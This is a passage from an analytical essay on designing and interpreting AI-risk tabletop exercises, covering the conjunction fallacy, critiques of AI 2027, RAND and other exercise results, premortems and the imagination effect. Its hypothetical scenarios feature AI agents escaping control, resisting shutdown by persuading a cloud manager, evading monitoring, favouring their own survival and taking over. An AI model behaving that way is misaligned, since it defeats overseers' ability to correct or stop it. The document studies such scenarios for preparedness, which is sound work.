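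Some details make an event seem more likely than others do. In another experiment, students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman with a smuggling conviction. When the list included his having killed an employee, 23 percent ranked that as more likely than his being a drug addict. The figure was 50 percent when the list said he had killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police. The researchers found that naming a cause or motive tends to raise an event's judged probability when it explains the event reasonably well, seems fairly likely in itself and does not immediately come to mind. A clever, convincing explanation of how the agent escaped meets all three conditions, so the detail a designer is most pleased with may distort judgement the most.

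### Whether participants misread the question

Critics object that participants may have understood the words differently from the experimenters. In conversation, people can take "probable" to mean something other than mathematical probability. "And" can also join two groups instead of picking out their overlap. For example, someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party doesn't mean only the colleagues who are friends. If participants took "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group, they were right to give it a higher number.

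Tversky and Kahneman had tested a problem that used neither word. They told students that a die with four green faces and two red ones would be rolled 20 times, and asked them to pick a sequence of colours that would win them $25 if it appeared. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another added a green at the start, so it could appear only if the shorter one did too. Among the 125 students playing for real money, 65 percent chose the longer sequence, apparently because its mix of colours looked more like the die's.

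The wording of the Linda problem remained in dispute. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig found that students' estimates were much higher for "bank tellers and active feminists" than for "bank tellers", but not for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Almost a third of those who got the first phrase spontaneously asked what it meant. Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to run experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), they gave each group a different description and asked how many of 100 people like Linda fitted it. Hertwig proposed the phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which he expected to remove the ambiguity and the conjunction effect, while Kahneman expected the effect to remain.

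The first experiment also included a question about one unrelated occupation. The second left it out, at Hertwig's suggestion. In the third, designed by Kahneman, there were five more unrelated descriptions, and participants ranked everything before estimating. Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study online with 1,032 people and no unrelated descriptions (*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, 2021). The table gives the average estimates out of 100.

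| Study | Bank tellers | Joined by "and" | Joined by "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues, experiment 1 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Mellers and colleagues, experiment 2 | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, experiment 3 | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Hertwig's phrase removed the effect only in the second experiment. Like that experiment, the replication left out unrelated descriptions, but it had far more participants and found the effect with both phrases. This is good evidence that the meaning of "and" does not explain the Linda result. Before the replication, Hertwig, Benz and Krauss had returned to the meaning of "and" in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and* (2008), and Tentori and Crupi had disputed their argument in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again* (2011).

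The effect isn't universal, though. Participants in the same studies read about James, a rebellious former child prodigy from a bohemian family, and estimated how many people like him were Republicans, or Republicans and artists. Estimates for the combination were higher than for Republicans alone in some of the 2001 experiments, but slightly (not significantly) lower in the replication. Neither study repeated the questions about floods and diplomacy, which are closest to an exercise premise.

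The form of the question also affects people's estimates. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The combination got a higher figure than heart attacks alone from 65 percent of students. The share was 25 percent when the questions asked for numbers out of 100 men, and 11 percent when students also estimated the number of men over 55 first. An organiser who needs estimates can therefore ask, "Out of 100 futures like ours, in how many does an agent escape?", and then ask in how many of those futures it escapes through a staff account.

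### What details cost and what they buy

Suppose that a designer adds six details to the bare premise that an agent has escaped:

1. The agent paid through an account that staff had given it.
2. The computers belong to large American cloud companies.
3. Some of the computers are in other countries.
4. Staff discover the escape outside office hours.
5. The developer waits a day before telling the government.
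6. A journalist already has the story by then.

Suppose each detail has a probability of 0.7, given the escape and the details before it. Given an escape, the probability that all six details are true is 0.7⁶, or about 0.12. The probability that the first two are true, which are the ones in the well-made premise, is 0.7², or 0.49. If the chance of an escape, P(S), is 2 percent, the story with two details has a probability of about 1 percent and the story with six has a probability of about 0.24 percent.

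Each detail in the longer story is more likely than not, but at least one would be wrong in 88 percent of escapes. Lebow makes a similar calculation about a chain of events in which Mozart lives to 65, changes the course of European art and politics, and thereby prevents the world wars. Even if each of five steps had a 50 percent chance, the chance of all five happening would be 3 percent.

Details can also change the answer to the question. Suppose that the probability of failing to shut the agent down is 0.9 if some of its computers are in a country that refuses to cooperate, and 0.65 otherwise, and that an escape has a 20 percent chance of involving such a country. Then

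P(F | S) = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.7

If the designer writes the uncooperative country into the premise, the players are estimating the 0.9. Their estimate may be accurate for that case, but anyone who quotes it as the overall chance of failure after an escape will overstate the danger.

Details give the players something to work on. A lawyer told only that "an AI agent has escaped" cannot say which court to approach, because that depends on where the computers it is running on are located. An official cannot decide whom to wake without knowing whose computers they are. Players who lack such facts will either invent their own and end up discussing different events, or fall back on general statements about the need for coordination.

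Tversky and Kahneman describe this trade-off for forecasts. A forecast that inflation will be between 6 and 9 percent may be more useful than one of 3 to 12 percent, even though the wider range is more likely to be right. An exercise designer can be even more specific, because a premise doesn't have to come true to be useful. A very unlikely set of details does no harm if it leads players to a real weakness and nobody mistakes the story for a forecast.

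Designers can decide whether to include a detail by asking if changing it would change what the players do. By this test, the premise would include the location of the computers but leave out the rogue agent's name, along with its motives unless the players are going to negotiate with it. When a detail matters but could easily have been different, the designer can run the exercise again with it changed, or ask players halfway through what they would do if it were different. It also helps to print the bare event on a separate line from the story and ask for the probability of that event alone.

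### AI 2027

The best-known detailed AI scenario is *AI 2027*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it builds increasingly capable AI systems. Agent-1, finished in late 2025, is very good at helping with AI research. In September 2027, Agent-4 does this research better than any human, and 300,000 copies of it run at about 50 times human thinking speed. The story then splits into two endings. In the darker one, AI takes over and humanity does not survive.

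*Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay by one writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, describes the method as repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step. The resulting story is coherent but, like the six details above, unlikely as a whole even though each step is likely.

The method also tends to make events happen too fast. A writer who always picks the most plausible next step leaves out every surprise, because each one is unlikely. The MIRI essay calls the result "unrealistically smooth". A war over Taiwan, tariffs on chips or strict new laws could each slow AI down, and the essay argues that surprises can slow progress more than they can speed it up.

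The most likely date for an event (the mode) can therefore be earlier than the date by which it has an even chance of happening (the median). Suppose that in 2025 someone gave an event a 20 percent chance of happening in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029, 10 percent in 2030 and 45 percent later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the event has an 80 percent chance of not happening that year, and the median falls in 2030. The MIRI essay put the loss of human control at the end of 2027 in its most likely story, and the median at around 2030 or 2031. A reader who took the title as the central forecast would have been off by several years.

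The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticized AI 2027 more harshly in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. It reminded him of the Linda problem, because people love vivid, concrete scenarios but are not good at estimating probabilities from them. He complained that AI 2027 gave no probabilities for other scenarios, and called it a "house of improbable longshots". To illustrate, he supposed that the story needed eight independent developments, each with a 5 percent chance, which would make the probability of all eight about 4 in 100 billion.

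The comparison with Linda is fair as a warning to readers, though Marcus offers no evidence of how likely readers thought the scenario was. His calculation is much weaker. The steps are not independent, since an AI that does excellent research makes the next AI more likely, and he chose the 5 percent himself. If each of the eight steps had a 70 percent chance given the ones before it, the result would be 6 percent. Even a correct calculation would apply only to this story. AI could escape human control by many other routes, just as Linda could be a bank teller without being a feminist, so the total risk must be higher than the probability of the story.

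The authors had already answered part of this criticism in the scenario and its supporting material. They present the story as one plausible way things could go fast, and acknowledge in its first footnote and elsewhere that it moves faster than they expect. The MIRI essay wished they had made this more visible. An appendix gives three forecasts for superhuman coding, a main step in the story. By Marcus's account, only one gave it even a 50 percent chance by 2027, and all three allowed that it might come much later, possibly after 2050. The authors also encouraged critics to propose alternative models. These replies answer the charge that they mistook a story for a forecast, but they do little for readers who skip the footnotes and the appendix.

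On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its AI timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of its authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The update gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

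The main evidence in the update is an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. Marcus had identified AI that truly advances AI research as the first longshot, on which the rest of the story depended, although he specifically doubted that it would arrive by the end of 2025. The estimate is evidence about the world, so it is a good reason to raise a probability, whereas rereading the scenario is not. The update's forecasts concern how soon certain abilities will arrive, and they don't by themselves support the scenario's other details. One such detail is a company's lead of three months or more over its rivals, which the MIRI essay describes as very wrong.

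An organiser can base an exercise on a single event from *AI 2027*. In the story, China steals the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model, in early 2027. "A foreign government has stolen the weights of an American company's best model" is a workable premise by itself. It is also more probable than the whole story leading up to the theft, because such a theft could happen in many other ways.

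### Choosing a set of premises

A designer can write every premise well and still end up with a misleading set. American emergency planners once derived a national list of capabilities, the things they wanted to be able to do in a disaster, from 15 planning scenarios. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 12 of the 15 concerned terrorism, which skewed the list towards terrorist threats.

An unweighted count gives a capability that is useful only against terrorists a score of 12 out of 15, compared with 3 for one that is useful in everything except terrorism. Careful work on any single scenario would not correct this imbalance.

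An agency could make the same mistake with AI by commissioning five exercises about escaped agents and none about a company using AI to seize power. It could also have the developer discover every escape. Or it could make every alarm real, which would give officials no practice at deciding when to stand down.

Mengesha and colleagues sample for variety, which reduces this bias only along the dimensions that designers think to list. When the team compared its scenario library with five future worlds described by the British government, every scenario fitted at least two. But most were a better fit for a world in which AI takes off than for one in which it advances slowly.

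Virmajoki's approach to history suggests a way to find dimensions that a team has missed. Tetlock and Belkin worried that each school of thought would produce counterfactuals to suit itself. Virmajoki would instead map the possibilities that each school's theory allows. An agency could ask people who expect rapid AI progress and people who expect slow progress to write premises separately, and compare what each group left out. Each group may well find the other's premises implausible, but can still play through them in an exercise.

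## Running the exercise: what assuming the event has brought to light

Once players have accepted a premise, the exercise can be short. RAND designed its Robot Insurgency exercise to take two hours and need no preparation. Smith and colleagues published the results of four runs in October 2025. Notetakers recorded the judgements the players were trying to make, and the capabilities and prewritten plans they wished they had.

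### An attack nobody could trace

In the first turn, an expert briefed the players on the cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players could question the expert, but the scenario did not identify a culprit. All four groups tried to work out who was responsible, and Smith and colleagues found that the players' advice depended on the answer:

- If China was responsible, players said, the attack was an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
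- If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If a rogue AI agent was responsible, the United States would need China's help within days to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

A government can't easily mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation, so the players could not hedge by doing a little of each. This finding doesn't depend much on how likely an AI insurgency is, because the United States might suffer a large cyberattack, fail to trace it and face the same choice. It does depend on the designers withholding the culprit's identity. If the briefing had begun with "AI agents have attacked Los Angeles", the players could have gone straight to cooperation with China without noticing that it conflicted with mobilising.

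The players then looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, which they called no-regret options. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles. Mengesha and colleagues use the same term differently, for capabilities that help in many scenarios. The label is a little generous, because isolating a data centre cuts off everyone who relies on it, and officials might well regret that if it turned out not to have been compromised.

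All four groups also doubted that the country could shut down robots, vehicles and industrial controls on a large scale. They wanted to shut down only the riskiest systems, but did not know whether that was possible. To do it, the government would need to know which machines were in use and have arrangements with the companies that make and run them, including companies abroad. Some players thought each machine would need a physical switch, since an attacker who controlled its software could make it ignore an electronic command. When players wanted a list of infrastructure to protect, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

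The players' ignorance is only weak evidence that the inventory they wanted doesn't exist, because somebody in an agency may already have it. Of the 50 players in the four runs, 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations. The third run had 11 analysts, 9 of them junior, and one current or former government staff member. The exercise produced a good question for the agencies, which they can answer without another exercise.

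### What changed when the culprit was an AI

In the second turn, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide. All four groups wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Every group thought it would need China's cooperation, and players suggested setting up a private channel to Beijing before any such crisis.

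In one run, players pointed out that agents this widespread had probably compromised the world's telecommunications, so there might be no safe way to contact the companies and allies that everyone recommended coordinating with. Two groups discussed the public's role but could not agree on it. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

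Many players concluded that an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far. That conclusion comes almost entirely from the script, which had the agents spread worldwide before the players heard of them and so gave the players no chance to stop the spread. An agency that wants to estimate P(F | S), the probability of failing to shut down an agent that has copied itself onto some rented computers, can learn little from this turn. The point about communications is more widely useful, since any attack that reached the telephone and internet networks would create the same problem.

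At the end, the facilitator asked the players to reconsider their earlier advice. Two groups also worked backwards from the crisis to what might have prevented it. They raised concerns that a government requirement for shutdown switches in so many products could harm security and civil rights. Attackers could target the switches.

### Which findings would survive without the premise

Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine AI scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. He describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". Readers can apply that standard to the results by asking whether each finding would still matter if the assumed event never happened.

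Four other sets of exercises produced very different answers. Smith and colleagues ran ten exercises with 119 participants using Viral Uplift, another RAND scenario. Their report, with Anton Shenk as lead author, came out in April 2026. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the sessions with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, a Canadian research institute.

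The other two are closer to war games, because the players' choices change the story. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 games of Intelligence Rising, in which governments and technology companies compete to develop advanced AI. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a four-hour game for 8 to 14 people, which the group has run more than 30 times.

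| Exercise | What players assume | A main finding | Does it depend on the premise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral Uplift | An AI-generated virus has escaped by accident and caused a pandemic | Better biological surveillance is the most important need | No, it would also help in a natural pandemic |
| European exercises | Criminals are using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks | Officials need an agreed threshold for declaring a crisis | Very little |
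| European exercises | The same | Acting against the model's developer is politically costly | Yes, because the government had funded the developer |
| Intelligence Rising | States and companies are racing to build advanced AI | Companies move faster than governments can regulate them | Largely, because the designers built this into the game |
| AI Futures Project's game | A US company has an AI that codes better than any human, and China has stolen it | Most games end with superintelligence | Largely, because the organisers set the pace of AI progress |

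Surveillance for new diseases is an easy recommendation to accept because it would benefit even a government that never faces an AI-generated virus. Other questions in Viral Uplift depend more on the premise. Players disagreed about whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. The exercise cannot settle how much AI adds to the danger, because it starts from a pandemic that AI has already caused.

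In each European session, 15 to 20 officials acted as a national cabinet responding to a crisis in which criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards. The new model was open-weight, so anyone could download and run it, and officials could no longer control its use by pressuring one company.

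Shamir and colleagues found that officials had no agreed point at which a series of cyberattacks became a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing when they needed to respond to it. A designer could have prevented that debate by stating in the premise that a national crisis had begun. That would have given the officials more time to discuss the response, but hidden one of the exercise's best findings.

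### When the rules produce the result

Intelligence Rising usually has two government teams and two company teams. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and how to use its AI research effort, which moves it along a fixed tree of possible technologies. The facilitator then decides the results, sometimes by rolling dice.

The designers say they built the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that, in most games, companies make progress faster than governments can govern it. Players could have avoided this by acting early, so their failure to do so is some evidence about how people behave under these rules. It is much weaker evidence about real governments, which, unlike those in the game, are not limited to two actions at a time.

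Other results also depend partly on the facilitators' rules. Players found it harder to nationalise AI companies in the United States than in China, but the facilitators had imposed extra checks on American attempts to represent opposition in Congress or the courts. Even when players agreed to slow down and nobody broke the agreement, a dice roll typically helped decide how the story ended. The share of games that end well therefore reflects the odds the facilitators set as well as the players' choices.

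The players' unprompted behaviour is more informative. Those representing the Chinese government and a Chinese company often sat together and planned as one team, although the game presented them as separate teams. This shows what the players expected of China, which may not match what China would do.

The review's evidence comes from three facilitators who also helped design the game and write the paper. They had completed documentation forms for only 17 of the 43 games and had to rely on memory for many of the others. In an earlier version of the paper, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) say that running the games greatly increased their concern about the consequences of an AI race. Some of that increase may reflect real lessons about why agreements fail, but because the game is built around a race, it can't provide evidence of how likely a real one is.

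The AI Futures Project starts its game in April 2027 of its *AI 2027* scenario because it considers this the last point in the story that is close to a robust prediction. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes a game in which he played the AI. Its abilities grew at the scenario's pace, with each 30-minute round covering a few months. A dice roll determined its values, and it would choose its own survival over doing what was right for humanity. On this schedule, superintelligence arrives by the end of most games unless the players stop it.

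The game and the scenario also influenced each other. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, about 25 tabletop exercises informed the scenario, which now sets the game's starting point and pace. A game that turns out like the scenario is therefore not independent evidence that either is right.

### Experiments with assumed failure

The most relevant experiments concern the premortem, in which a team assumes that its plan has failed and explains why. In the version that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Each person privately writes down possible reasons, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, until the team has recorded every reason.

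Klein describes a military software project in which a previously silent team member said during the premortem that the program would not run well on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would solve the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

Klein also made the most often repeated claim about the method, that people are 30 percent better able to "correctly identify reasons" for an outcome if they imagine that it has already happened. His source was *Back to the Future*, an experimental paper by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). *The premortem*, a review of the research, points out that the paper reports about 30 percent more reasons but does not assess their quality. Klein added the word "correctly", and the extra reasons may have been bad ones.

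Mitchell and colleagues also tested whether looking back or certainty produced the effect, by separately varying whether an event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain. In their first experiment, timing made little difference but certainty made a large one. People explaining a certain event wrote longer explanations, and a higher proportion of their reasons referred to particular happenings. This suggests that an organiser can write "An agent escaped yesterday" or "An agent will escape in March" and get similar results, as long as players treat the escape as certain.

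Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*. They gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak and assigned them to five conditions. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed its pros and cons, or only its cons. Listing cons also directs attention to failure, so the larger drop suggests that treating the failure as certain lowers confidence further. After the students proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

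However, treating an outcome as certain does not by itself lower confidence. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, asked 53 students to judge a university's plan to handle a possible security breach by giving everyone five days to change their email password. Some imagined that the plan had failed completely, some imagined that it had succeeded completely, and some did an unrelated task. Only the group that imagined failure differed from the unrelated-task group in how its confidence changed.

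Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Nobody carried out the students' plans, so these experiments can't show whose confidence was closer to the truth. Gallop and Bischoff came closer to testing that in a 2016 experiment, which *The premortem* describes. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Each team then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a contact-detonated torpedo with a proximity fuse, which would set it off when it came near a target.

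The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew which surprises had occurred. Expert judges scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique the team had used. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both, and were better at finding those surprises. This is the best evidence here that assuming a failure can reveal real weaknesses. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the assumption, because a premortem also includes other steps, such as writing privately before anyone speaks.

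People may also look for causes in the wrong places. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted basketball and fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining a bad result reduced overconfidence, but it also made people more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, especially compared with people who had imagined a good result. The researchers found no difference in whether people acted to improve their results.

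An agency explaining a failed shutdown could make the same mistake by overlooking its own outdated phone list and dwelling on how clever the agent was. A facilitator can guard against this by asking each agency to name at least one cause of the failure that it could have addressed.

A premortem also assumes more than most exercises do. In the running example, the organiser would tell players that an agent had escaped and that the authorities had failed to shut it down within 48 hours, taking both S and F as given. This is a sensible way to look for causes of failure, but it doesn't provide an estimate of P(F | S), even if the players can explain the failure. An agency that needs both the causes and an estimate could let the players attempt the shutdown first, and then tell them that it failed.

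### What exercises miss

Exercises rarely have a comparison group like the brainstorming teams in the torpedo experiment. Without one, an organiser can't tell whether the exercise uncovered a weakness or just prompted people to mention one they already knew about. Suppose a group names 14 weaknesses in the government's response after playing through an escape. If a similar group names 13 of them after two hours of ordinary discussion, the exercise has added only one. It's unclear whether Viral Uplift uncovered the need for biological surveillance, because public health experts were recommending it long before anyone ran the scenario.

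An agency could make the comparison cheaply by randomly assigning half its staff to the exercise and half to an ordinary meeting on the same subject. Outside experts could then judge the two groups' lists of weaknesses without knowing which group wrote which. The exercise would justify its extra cost if its players found more weaknesses that later checks confirmed were real.

Comparing runs of an exercise is less reliable. Smith and colleagues slightly changed the Robot Insurgency story and the response options between runs to sharpen the discussion. Those changes, or the different mix of players, could explain any difference in results. The team has proposed future runs in which players can quickly identify the attacker. If similar groups played with and without that ability, RAND could see how much it helps within the story.

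One person played two versions of the AI Futures Project's game. In the first, a US government that feared losing control of AI led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China feared AI instead, and the AIs won easily. The difference may mean that a pause depends on American leadership, but one game of each kind is too few to tell. The organiser thought China's players could have acted more boldly. The second game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to persuade anyone.

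Another comparison was possible with Intelligence Rising, whose designers introduced a version with a tree of possible AI policies in 2023 but left those games out of their review. Comparing the versions might have shown whether government teams stay slow when they can choose from ready-made policies.

Even a well-designed comparison can reveal only failures that follow from the premise. The attack in Robot Insurgency kills people and disrupts services across the country, so the exercise can't show whether officials would notice an agent quietly renting computers. It also can't show how they would handle a false alarm, because the second turn confirms that the danger is real.

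The questions organisers ask also limit the answers they get. RAND's notetakers were looking for capabilities and plans that the players wanted, and they found seven main capabilities and five plans. The players did not have to pay for any of them or give up one to get another. The list would be more useful to the agency if organisers asked players to choose three, and more balanced if they also asked which existing arrangements worked.

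### Assumptions that enter during play

Players need more than the premise to tell a story, and they supply much of the rest. In the version of the AI Futures Project's game with a worried China, AIs gained power early by persuading people. Once AI was capable enough, every important character had to rely on AI advisers, which exploited disagreements among the humans. The person who had played both versions was not sure that real AIs would be as persuasive. The lesson about relying on AI advisers therefore depends on an assumption about how persuasive AIs would be, as well as on the starting premise.

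Added assumptions can also make an AI look weaker than it would be. Adler had to devise a superintelligence's plans, and he points out that they were probably worse than anything a real one would come up with. Defeating the AI in such a game may therefore not show that a group could defeat a real superintelligence.

Players can accept the same premise and still assume different things. In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, which Smith and colleagues ran six times, China announces a $200 billion programme to develop, within 12 months, artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly meaning AI that can match people at any intellectual task. An American company then claims to have achieved it and asks the government for support. Players who thought the first country to develop AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up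 some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Players' definitions of AGI also affected how much time they thought they had. The premise left these questions open, so players answered them with opinions they already held.

A facilitator can grant the premise and still challenge what players add to it:

1. Display the premise and ask players to accept only what it states. "An agent has copied itself onto rented computers" does not commit anyone to believing that the agent is hostile, brilliant or persuasive.
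2. If a player disputes the premise, write down the objection for the debriefing and carry on. If the objection also affects the response, discuss it immediately. A player who doubts that the agent could have rented computers without an identity check has suggested a record that investigators could look for.
3. Have a notetaker list every important assumption that enters during play, and record whether it came from the script, a player, the facilitator or a dice roll.
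4. Before the group relies on a new assumption, ask why it would be true given the escape, and what could prevent it. Give one player the job of arguing against it, and change that player each turn. Two or three minutes is usually enough.
5. If the disagreement is about a fact, assign somebody to check it. If it is a matter of judgement, ask the players how likely each version is and play the likelier one. Return to the other version before the end, even if only for ten minutes.
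6. At the end, go through the findings and ask which of them would change if each added assumption were false. Record each finding together with the assumptions it needs.

The facilitator's decisions need the same scrutiny, because players are less likely to question the person running the session. A second facilitator can be responsible for challenging those decisions.

Suppose that the person playing the agent announces that it has talked a cloud company's night manager into ignoring a shutdown order. The facilitator accepts the escape but asks why the manager would believe the agent. After a short argument, the group decides that this would work in 40 percent of escapes. If it works, the shutdown is certain to fail. If it doesn't, the players think the shutdown still has a 50 percent chance of failing. Then

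P(F | S) = 1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7

If nobody had challenged the announcement, the group would have played only the case in which persuasion works, and could have left thinking that any shutdown after an escape would fail. The challenge also gives them a reason to ask the cloud company whether one employee can block a shutdown order. If so, the company can require a second person's approval, which would also be a sensible precaution against human fraudsters.

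## How imagining an event makes it seem more likely

The players who argued about the night manager didn't argue about the escape, because the exercise required them to accept it. Accepting it may have made an escape seem more likely to them. In experiments going back to the 1970s, people who imagined or explained an event usually later judged it more likely, although they had learned nothing new about it. This imagination effect is the main reason to expect players' estimates of P(S), the probability of an escape, to drift upwards during an exercise.

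### The founding experiments

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In one, before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. This comparison measures the difference between the groups, but not how far either had moved from its original opinion.

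In the other experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the most recent championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would reach a major bowl game, a prestigious match at the end of the season. But their predictions of the team's record showed no such effect. This is odd, because a good season largely means a good record, and it suggests that the effect is less reliable than it appeared in the election experiment.

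In experiments published by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter in 1982, participants who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. The researchers collected the estimates about arrest by telephone the same evening, in what seemed to be an unrelated survey. No participants said they had noticed a connection, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the experimenters wanted.

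The same team asked some homeowners to imagine using a cable television service and told others about its features. Rivadulla-Duró (2025), in *The Prima Facie View of Perceptual Imagination*, reports that 47.4 percent of those who imagined using it later subscribed, compared with 19.5 percent of the others. This may have little to do with probability, since imagining the service could have made people want it. *Imagine Before You Decide* (2025) warns policymakers that picturing one option can make them more likely to choose it. Players who spend an hour imagining a shutdown order may therefore come to favour that response, regardless of how likely they think it is.

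Imagining can also make an event seem less likely. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985, reprinted 2012) describes an experiment in which people tried to imagine catching a disease. Those who found its symptoms easy to imagine rated their own chance of catching it higher than people who had only read about it did, and those who found the symptoms hard to imagine rated it lower. An exercise could have either effect. Players who easily picture an agent renting computers may raise P(S), while players who get stuck on how it would pay for them may lower it.

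### Why imagining might have this effect

Both Carroll and Sherman's team explained their results by the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event's likelihood by how easily examples or scenarios come to mind. Imagining an event once makes it easier to imagine again, and people mistake that ease for a sign that the event is likely. Rivadulla-Duró points out that they can make this mistake even if they remember that they only imagined the event. Reminding players that the story is fictional may therefore do little to stop it from seeming more likely.

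Earlier researchers thought that explaining an event makes it seem more likely because people build a chain of causes leading to it, and the chain still seems convincing after the task ends. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, describe a 1977 experiment in which people read psychiatric patients' case histories and then explained why a patient might later have done something, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, but afterwards they thought the patient more likely to do it. In another experiment, people who had explained a theory were still more confident in it a week later.

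Carroll found no difference in how much people changed their estimates between those who explained an event and those who only imagined it. If causal explanation fully accounted for the effect, those who explained the event should have changed their estimates more. However, someone who imagines Carter winning may well think of reasons for it without being asked.

In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler (1991) reviewed this research and proposed a more general cause. To imagine or explain an event, people temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it fits the evidence. This changes how they see the problem, how they weigh the evidence and what further information they look for, so they neglect other possibilities. Koehler concluded that any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it.

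This account bears most directly on exercises, because their central instruction is to treat the premise as true. Suppose the players know that developers monitor their agents closely. Someone estimating P(S) without assuming the premise would count the monitoring as a reason to doubt that an agent could escape. A player who has already accepted the escape instead has to explain how the agent got past the monitoring, and may leave thinking that monitoring is easy to evade.

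The three explanations lead to different expectations about how an organiser's presentation of the premise would affect P(S):

| If the cause is | A plain one-line premise would | A vivid film of the escape would |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of imagining | Raise P(S) a little | Raise it more |
| Causal explanation | Raise it if players work out how the agent escaped | Raise it more if the film shows how |
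| Treating the escape as true | Raise it | Add little |

If Koehler is right, an organiser can't solve the problem by making the premise dull. The three causes could also act together, since players in a typical exercise accept the premise, picture it and discuss how it came about.

### Inflated estimates of what follows

People can overestimate how likely an outcome is without imagining it vividly. In *Inflation of Conditional Predictions*, Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) told 30 students about a task in which people see a word and give the first word that comes to mind. The students then saw 45 pairs of words and estimated what percentage of people would respond to the first word with the second. Their estimates averaged 49.6 percent, while the true average was 9.4 percent. Every student's average was too high. For one set of pairs, about 4 percent of people gave the second word, but the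 students' average guess was about 62 percent.

The researchers think that the second word draws attention to the aspects of the first word that fit it. Someone who sees "bank" followed by "river" thinks of the side of a river, so "river" seems like an obvious response, even though they might never have thought of rivers if they had seen only "bank".

The students were estimating a conditional probability, the chance of a response given a word. So an exercise may distort P(F | S), the probability that a shutdown fails after an escape, as well as P(S), the probability of the escape itself. Players asked how likely the shutdown is to fail may think of slow courts and foreign data centres, while players asked how likely it is to succeed may think of cloud companies that can close an account in minutes.

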